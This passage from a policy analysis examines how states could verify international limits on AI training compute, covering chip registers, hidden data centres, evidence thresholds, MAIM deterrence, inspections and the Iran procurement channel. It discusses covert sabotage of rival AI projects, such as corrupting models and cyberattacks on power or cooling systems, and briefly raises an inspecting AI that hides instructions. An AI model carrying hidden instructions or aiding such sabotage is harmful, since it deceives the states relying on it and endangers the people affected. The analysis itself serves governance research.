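time = total operations ÷ (chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

With H100s running at half their peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second, the results are:

| H100s | Where the number comes from | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Rough limit of satellite detection | 10 MW | 28 hours |
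| 758 | US remote-access threshold | 1 MW | 15 days |
| 16 | Proposed international limit | 20 kW | 2 years |

The last row suggests why Scher and colleagues want such a low limit. That limit would be almost impossible to enforce by looking for buildings, since 16 H100s fit in two servers and use no more power than a restaurant kitchen can. They would combine intelligence, sales records, mandatory reporting, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They also accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

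### The case for tracking chips first

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend monitoring both chips and buildings but expect chips to be the more reliable target. Chips come from very few places, whereas hidden buildings may be hard to find. The size of any one building also matters less as developers get better at training one model across several sites.

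The last point is the strongest. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few dozen factories could record each chip before anyone could hide it. Location checks and site visits could then confirm that the chip reached its data centre and stayed there.

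If this worked, officials would need to search for hidden data centres only once, when an agreement began, because every chip made after that would already be on the register. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a secret factory for advanced chips is infeasible today and would in any case be larger and easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

#### Chips sold before the register began

A register that began in 2027 would not include the tens of millions of H100-equivalents already in use, so their holders would have to declare them. A state that wanted a secret reserve could leave some out, as Iraq did with some of its uranium before 1991. An owner could also report working chips as scrapped, so inspectors would want to see the remains.

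Hidden chips become a smaller share of the world's stock over time. If a state hid 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it would have 2% of the world's stock. If that stock grew 2.5-fold each year, the hidden chips would make up about 0.3% of it two years later, and some would have worn out. But developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, so an old reserve can still become more useful.

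#### Chips that China makes itself

Inspectors at TSMC would not see chips that Chinese factories make for Huawei. By the end of 2025 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, measured by the chips' rated speed. A foreign government would need Beijing's agreement to count the Chinese-made chips at the factory.

Without it, estimates of China's compute vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.12 million H100-equivalents covers chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels, including Huawei's chips. Adding its central estimate for smuggling gives about 1.8 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, because it also includes chips abroad that Chinese companies rent. That range is 3 million wide, equivalent to thirty clusters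 of 100,000 H100-equivalents each.

Large numbers of Huawei's chips still need large buildings, so looking for the building can work better than counting the chips. Epoch AI, for example, studied Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and estimates that it has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

#### Training spread over many sites

Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together. A developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents could divide them among 20 such sites, each drawing about 5 megawatts, which is below the satellite limit. This makes counting chips more important but also harder, because the register would have to include small buyers. Exempting them to save them trouble would leave out the holdings that a covert developer would use.

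Dividing the chips has costs for the developer as well. The sites have to exchange data over long distances, which slows training, and each one needs a landlord, a power contract and staff. Suppose each site has a 10% chance of discovery in a year, independently of the others:

chance of finding at least one of the 20 = 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

The 10% is invented, and a careful developer might keep the true figure much lower. But officials who find one site can question its staff and trace its suppliers, which may lead them to the others.

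### A covert project in 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026, assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of a world total of some 200 million. A 2% counting error would be 4 million H100-equivalents, enough for eight such projects. To detect one project as reliably as in the earlier example, officials would need a count with a standard deviation of about 0.08% of the total. Only a register that tracks individual chips from the factory onwards is likely to be that accurate.

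Finding the buildings might be easier. With today's chips, the project would draw about 500 megawatts, half the capacity of the New Carlisle site, and a single site drawing that much would need large, visible cooling equipment. But later chips will need less power for the same work, and the owner could split the project across 100 sites of 5,000 H100-equivalents each.

The number of chips is plausible. If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, smugglers had already moved more chips than that into China by the end of 2025, when the world had a tenth as many chips. But those chips went to many separate buyers. A single project would have to gather them under one owner, find engineers to run them, and keep everyone involved quiet for years.

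## What uncertainty does to relations and agreements between states

A government that cannaccount for 400,000 chips, or finds a rival's warehouse drawing 10 megawatts for no stated reason, has to act before it knows what it has found. It can ask for an explanation, demand an inspection, sabotage the site or bomb it, and each of these requires a different amount of evidence.

### How sure a government should be before it acts

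Call the probability of a covert programme p, the cost of acting on a false alarm F and the cost of a miss M. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore the better choice when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

In an invented example, a wasted inspection does 1 unit of harm, by taking up officials' time and annoying the host, and missing a programme does 50. The threshold for inspecting is then a probability of 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%, that a programme exists. Attacking an innocent data centre does 100 units of harm, so the threshold for attacking is 100 ÷ 150, or about 67%.

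In the earlier example, suspicion about a chip order rose from 2% to 23% after one strong finding and to 75% after two. One finding is enough to justify an inspection but far from enough to justify an attack. Two findings pass the attack threshold, but not if both came from the same informant or if the base rate was 0.2% instead of 2%. Nobody knows the base rate, yet a government's decision to bomb a data centre could depend on it.

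The rule also makes force look better than it is. It counts no harm from attacking a rival that really has a secret programme, although that rival will retaliate too. It also assumes that the attack ends the programme. If the attack only delays the programme and saves 10 of the 50, the threshold rises to 100 ÷ 110, or 91%.

### The same purchases seen from Beijing and Washington

An analyst in Beijing can build a case against the American companies from public statements alone. Four of them plan to spend $720–740 billion this year. All the major American laboratories have said they aim for human-level AI or superintelligence, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). The Defense Department has contracts with several of them. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has proposed a Manhattan Project to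 build superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) criticises this plan as likely to provoke China.

Other public facts suggest that Anthropic isn't a government front company. The department announced those contracts openly and later labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and governments don't usually treat their own front companies that way.

Washington's case also rests on published material. China adopted a national AI plan in 2017, and its leading laboratories describe their work as part of a strategy to lead the world by 2030. AI Frontiers notes that these firms must assist their government whenever it asks. The Pentagon has identified some chip buyers as having military ties, and the Chinese army has advertised for H100 servers. But a Chinese company that stockpiles chips may be preparing an ordinary cloud service, or may expect Washington to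 cut off its supply.

Hardly any of this evidence distinguishes a covert programme from a large AI industry in a country whose government cares about AI. Concealment is also weak evidence of a covert programme, since export controls give Chinese buyers a reason to hide even commercial purchases. American companies can buy chips openly, but their purchases don't show what they run on the chips.

### Deterrence by sabotage

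*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that states already deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built superintelligence and kept control of it could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control could endanger everyone, so rivals have a reason to sabotage the project in either case. According to the paper, sabotage would be fairly easy. If every government knows this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

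"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that governments make their possible responses clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. The responses begin with spying, followed by covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model or making chips fail more often, and open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. Missile strikes on data centres come later, though according to the paper they would probably be unnecessary. Burying a data centre would not protect it well, because construction could take three to five times as long and insiders and hackers could still reach it.

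The decision rule gives a different threshold for each response. Every cost in this table is invented:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Threshold if a miss costs 50 | Threshold if a miss costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Inspection | 1 | 2% | 0.02% |
| Covert sabotage | 10 | 17% | 0.2% |
| Open cyberattack | 30 | 38% | 0.6% |
| Missile strike | 100 | 67% | 2% |

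The last column is for leaders who believe that a missed programme would end their country's independence. Their threshold for a missile strike is 2%, so they would need no more evidence for a strike than the first case required for an inspection. Since 2% was also the base rate in the earlier example, they might bomb a site without knowing anything specific about it. But a strike on a nuclear power could end in nuclear war. If the harm from a false alarm is set at 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold for a strike goes back up to 67%. The threshold therefore depends on how leaders weigh these two disasters, neither of which has ever happened.

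The possibility of covert sabotage can also cause false alarms. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which helps a saboteur avoid detection. For the same reason, a developer whose run fails by accident may blame a rival.

#### Can rivals see enough?

An AI Frontiers essay argues that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable guides to progress, because better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter just as much. Its example is R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025 after building it for considerably less than American developers spent on their best models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The essay also argues that progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and that there are many laboratories to watch.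 Spying to monitor a rival's work looks much like spying to steal it. If each side fears it will notice a breakthrough too late, both may be tempted to strike first.

R1 is a weaker example than it looks, because DeepSeek published the model and it did not give China a monopoly. But it does show that estimates of ability based on chip counts can be badly wrong.

An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point compares AI with the first Soviet nuclear test. British and American aircraft caught radioactive particles from the explosion on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still didn't believe the Soviets had the bomb. There is no comparable way to detect superintelligence. The essay allows that uncertainty may not always lead to war. Doubt about the nuclear balance may encourage arms racing, but it may also make a state less confident that a first strike would work.

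The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, makes three main criticisms. The first, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), is that it is unclear what exactly would trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested that the trigger be thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he expects would take months to reach superintelligence and would be visible in that time. MIRI replies that reaching superintelligence might take much less time. Developers also automate their research gradually, so a rival may not be able to identify a particular day when they crossed the line.

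MIRI's second criticism is that sabotage would only slow a project. Developers can restore a saved copy of the model, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI's third criticism is that the plan is circular, because Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat.

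The paper has partial answers to these points. It describes the standoff as unlikely to last for decades, so a delay could be enough if governments used it to agree on verification. The charge of circularity also overlooks the owner's interests. If a rival can't tell a chatbot's data centre from a dangerous project, it may attack both, which gives the chatbot's owner a reason to let inspectors in. But this works only by putting ordinary data centres under threat, which MIRI likens to blackmail. The paper is also too optimistic in saying that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, which is doubtful for sites below about 10 megawatts.

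MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A large enough cluster would then be a violation whatever its purpose. States would also have to give up a lot of useful AI, so it is hard to imagine them accepting this unless they were already very frightened.

### Why states refuse inspections

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why even a state with nothing to hide often refuses inspections. Inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating may also learn where the state is weak, and their government could use that knowledge in a war. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to satisfy one side would be too dangerous for the other to accept.

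They show this with a model in which one state can arm in secret while another watches. Leaving aside the lower value of future benefits, a deal without inspections can hold if:

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. S is the total value the deal saves for the two sides. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

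If λ is 10%, G is 30, k is 1 and S is 5, the temptation is 3 − 1 = 2, and the deal holds only if τ is at least 33%. If satellites and spies can catch a third of attempts, the deal doesn't need inspectors. The naval powers limited battleships in 1922 in roughly this way. If satellites and spies catch only 10%, the arming state has to open its sites to inspectors. The deal then fails if the inspections needed to reach 33% also give the watching state a military advantage worth more than the deal.

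Coe and Vaynman find the problem in three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. Most American and Soviet agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself. Iraq had ended its weapons programmes but still obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, because it thought the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had this strong reason to obstruct whether or not it still had the programmes, so the obstruction was weak evidence of guilt, although many people took it as a sign of guilt.

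The model allows for misses but not for false alarms, which are a large part of the difficulty with AI compute. If an honest state has a 5% chance each quarter of triggering an accusation that ends the deal, the deal has only a 36% chance of lasting five years, even if nobody cheats. States may hesitate to reveal secrets for an agreement that fragile.

Inspections of AI data centres reveal more than inspections of most weapons sites. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that the same cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence agencies and the military. A monitor who checks whether a training run stayed below a limit could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where its shortages are and how its best laboratory works. Better analysis software would help the monitor both catch cheating and extract secrets from the same data, so the inspected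 state would share less. Daley thinks improved monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

Vaynman is a little more hopeful in her 2026 book, described in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. She argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can help adversaries reach arms control agreements.

### Confidential verification

Inspectors could verify compliance without seeing a state's secrets if a machine examined them and reported only whether the state had complied. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes one such scheme, in which states install simple monitoring devices in their data centres and build another data centre that both sides have checked. The devices could record what a cluster ran, and the shared data centre could test those records and release only the result.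 According to the paper, states couldn't verify rules about data-centre computations this way today, but could after about five years of serious effort. It is much less optimistic about verifying rules on AI in weapons.

The scheme would solve part of the problem, since it could let inspectors repeat a sample of declared training work without seeing the model. Harack and colleagues also describe hardware that could confirm a military's chips are following the rules without revealing their exact locations, so that the chips don't become targets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect a site and report only a verdict, though they call the idea speculative. Both sides would have to trust that the AI had no hidden instructions.

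But even a short report can leak information. Daley warns that a long series of them may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when the other side combines them with electricity data and job advertisements. Governments can also keep the reports and analyse them later with better software. Daley wants the inspected state to be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but a treaty's safeguards would have to withstand a foreign intelligence service, which is much harder.

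The larger gap is that the devices monitor only declared data centres. Harack and colleagues acknowledge how hard it is to prove that something doesn't exist. When a count of chips comes up short, someone still has to visit buildings that the state never declared. Confidential verification is least useful in those buildings, which may include the state's most sensitive military sites.

### Advance notice of large purchases

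States could agree to tell each other about large chip purchases before they happen. A notice would prove very little, because a covert buyer can file one too, but a missing notice could be good evidence. Suppose 2% of routine buyers and 40% of covert buyers fail to file on time. A missing notice then has a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises the probability that the buyer is covert from 2% to 29%. If 20% of routine buyers forget to file, the ratio falls to 2 and the probability rises only to 4%. The system therefore depends on administrative work, such as simple forms and reminders to honest companies.

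Notices would also show competitors who was about to expand, and perhaps push up the price of chips. The monthly reports that American rules now require for some exports go only to Washington, so they do not reassure Beijing about American purchases. Daley considers a different kind of notice, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. This would let both keep developing AI while reducing the risk of surprise, but a country that expected its lead to bring lasting victory would have little reason to take part.

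### The Iran procurement channel

The 2015 nuclear agreement went further and gave Iran an approved way to buy dual-use equipment that could serve a nuclear programme. A country that wanted to sell it submitted a proposal to the UN Security Council. According to *Information on the Procurement Channel*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the Council passed the proposal to a working group of China, France, Germany, Iran, Russia, Britain, the United States and the EU's foreign policy chief. The group made a recommendation, and the Council made the final decision. Under its rules (EEAS, 2016), the group met every three weeks and could invite the IAEA to observe. An Iranian authority had to sign a certificate stating how the buyer would use the goods.

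The goods were ordinary industrial products. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* lists machine tools, carbon fibre, capacitors and a pump among the first 16 proposals. About two thirds of the proposals came from Germany, and some involved equipment that the German government had refused to let companies export before the agreement.

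Countries used the channel less than one might expect. A UN Security Council (2017) presentation counted 18 proposals by July of that year. Vanessa Frazier, the diplomat who oversaw the resolution's implementation in 2024, gives the total since January 2016. Frazier (2024), in *Seventeenth six-month report of the Facilitator*, counts 52 proposals, an average of about six a year:

| Result | Proposals |
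|---|---|
| Approved | 37 |
| Not approved | 5 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Total | 52 |

Proposals took 50 days on average. None arrived in the six months before her report, although the Council received 14 notifications about light-water reactor equipment, which didn't need approval. By 2025 the working group had met 99 times and had nothing to review, according to the UN Security Council (2025).

It is hard to judge from these numbers whether the channel worked. Companies may have stayed away because the United States had left the agreement and restored its sanctions, or Iran may have bought some goods illegally. Much of the other verification had also broken down. Frazier reports that Iran had removed the monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the agreement, and that the agency had lost track of Iran's production and stock of centrifuges.

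The channel had the great advantage of making the purpose of an unapproved purchase less important. If Iran secretly bought a listed machine tool, that was a violation whether the tool was for centrifuges or car parts. Analysts had argued for months about the purpose of the aluminium tubes, although Iraq was breaking sanctions in either case.

A similar channel for AI chips would have far more to review. The group reviewed 13 proposals in seven meetings over one six-month period (UN Security Council, 2018). At the same rate per meeting, it would need about 30 years to review 1,000 chip orders if it met every three weeks. A larger staff could work much faster. The channel could also be limited to very large orders, but buyers would then have a reason to split them.

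Iran accepted special treatment in return for relief from sanctions. The United States is unlikely to let China review Microsoft's chip orders, and China can buy Huawei's chips without anyone's approval. A channel between the two countries might therefore work better if they notified each other of purchases and required approval only for sales to third countries that both consider dangerous.

### Questions and challenge inspections

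A state loses little by asking for an explanation, so it can ask even when its evidence is very weak. The answer is useful if the other side has to support it with evidence that others can check, such as serial numbers, leases and delivery records. Gigabyte needed only days to trace the rack in Shanghai once it had the serial number. A bare denial is much less useful, because a guilty state would issue one too.

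But a specific question can expose its source. If American officials ask about one room in one building, Chinese officials will wonder who told them. Coe and Vaynman mention this dilemma, in which revealing evidence of cheating makes future cheating harder to detect. To protect the source, American officials can ask about a whole region instead, but they'll get a vaguer answer.

On 25 September 2026, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). A channel could let officials explain a failed training run or a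 cyberattack before the other side retaliates. But the announcement is not an inspection agreement, and neither government has to believe what the other tells it.

In a challenge inspection, one state names a suspicious site and the other has to admit inspectors at short notice. The number of inspections matters as much as the right to demand them. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven, because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. If there were 20 suspicious tremors a year, one of them a real test, and inspectors chose at random, they would have a 15% chance of finding the test with three inspections and a 35% chance with seven. Over five years, with one secret test a year, the chance of catching at least one would be 56% with three inspections a year and 88% with seven.

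The gap between three and seven was substantial, but Daley stresses that neither number came from a scientist. Each government had chosen its number based on how much risk it could tolerate. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

A challenge inspection of an AI site also has to happen quickly. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could carry out 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the proposed treaty described earlier, in 28 hours. Inspectors who needed a week to arrive would find a finished model, or an empty disk if the owner had moved the model elsewhere. They would have a better chance of arriving in time at a cluster of 758 H100s, which would need 15 days. The inspected state will want time to hide secrets unrelated to the inspection, but that delay would also give it enough time to hide what the inspectors are looking for.

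### Who decides what an anomaly means

Suppose inspectors find the shortage of 400,000 chips discussed earlier, which was only weak evidence of a hidden cluster. A technical body could publish the likelihood ratio and its margin of error without calling the shortage either an accounting error or a violation. Each government would then apply its own prior estimate of the probability of a violation, and its own judgement of the harm from inspecting or not inspecting. A government that feared a secret programme might want an inspection, and one that feared spies might not, even if both accepted the technical finding.

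Daley's proposed agreement would give the technical work to a secretariat run by both the United States and China. He also wants a trusted panel to test in advance what the monitors can detect, so that opponents can't invent a new technical objection whenever an agreement is close. The political decision is harder to assign. Iran sat on the group that reviewed its purchases, but the Security Council had the last word. The United States and China can both veto the Council's decisions, so the Council could not rule against either.

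States could agree beforehand that any gap above a certain size automatically triggers an inspection. Nobody would have to make an accusation, which would avoid much diplomatic trouble. A cheater would try to keep the gap just below the limit, so states would still need the right to demand a few inspections for other reasons.

Officials can also be too slow to see a violation. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay about the *AI 2040* scenario, argues that people who want an agreement to succeed may explain away a real warning. Its evidence comes from an imagined future, but real officials have the same incentive. A diplomat who spent years negotiating an agreement is a poor choice to judge whether the other side has broken it, and so is an analyst who has long predicted a violation.

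### How false alarms wear a system down

The screening test described earlier flagged 67 of 1,000 orders, and 49 of those were innocent. After a few dozen investigations that find nothing, officials may start to ignore the flags. If they follow up only half, chosen at random, they will catch 45% of covert orders instead of 90%.

Over-reporting has a similar effect. Suppose companies pay a fine for failing to report a suspicious order but nothing for reporting an innocent one. They now report 500 of the 1,000 orders, including 19 of the 20 covert ones. Officials have time to check 67. If they choose at random, they will probably find two or three covert orders, whereas the 67 orders that the test had flagged included 18. A covert buyer could make this worse by sending false tips about its competitors.

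Fining companies for bad reports would reduce the number of reports, but it would also discourage honest companies from reporting real doubts. It may be better to ask companies for specific facts, such as an address that doesn't exist or a payment from an unrelated company, and to tell them which reports were useful.

A false alarm does less damage if officials learn from it. Suppose that one strong finding has raised the estimated probability that a site hosts a covert programme to 23%. An inspection with an 80% chance of detecting such a programme, if it exists, then finds nothing. The estimate should fall to about 6%. If the accusing government repeats its original suspicion the next month without new evidence, the other state has gained nothing by allowing the inspection and will have less reason to allow another.
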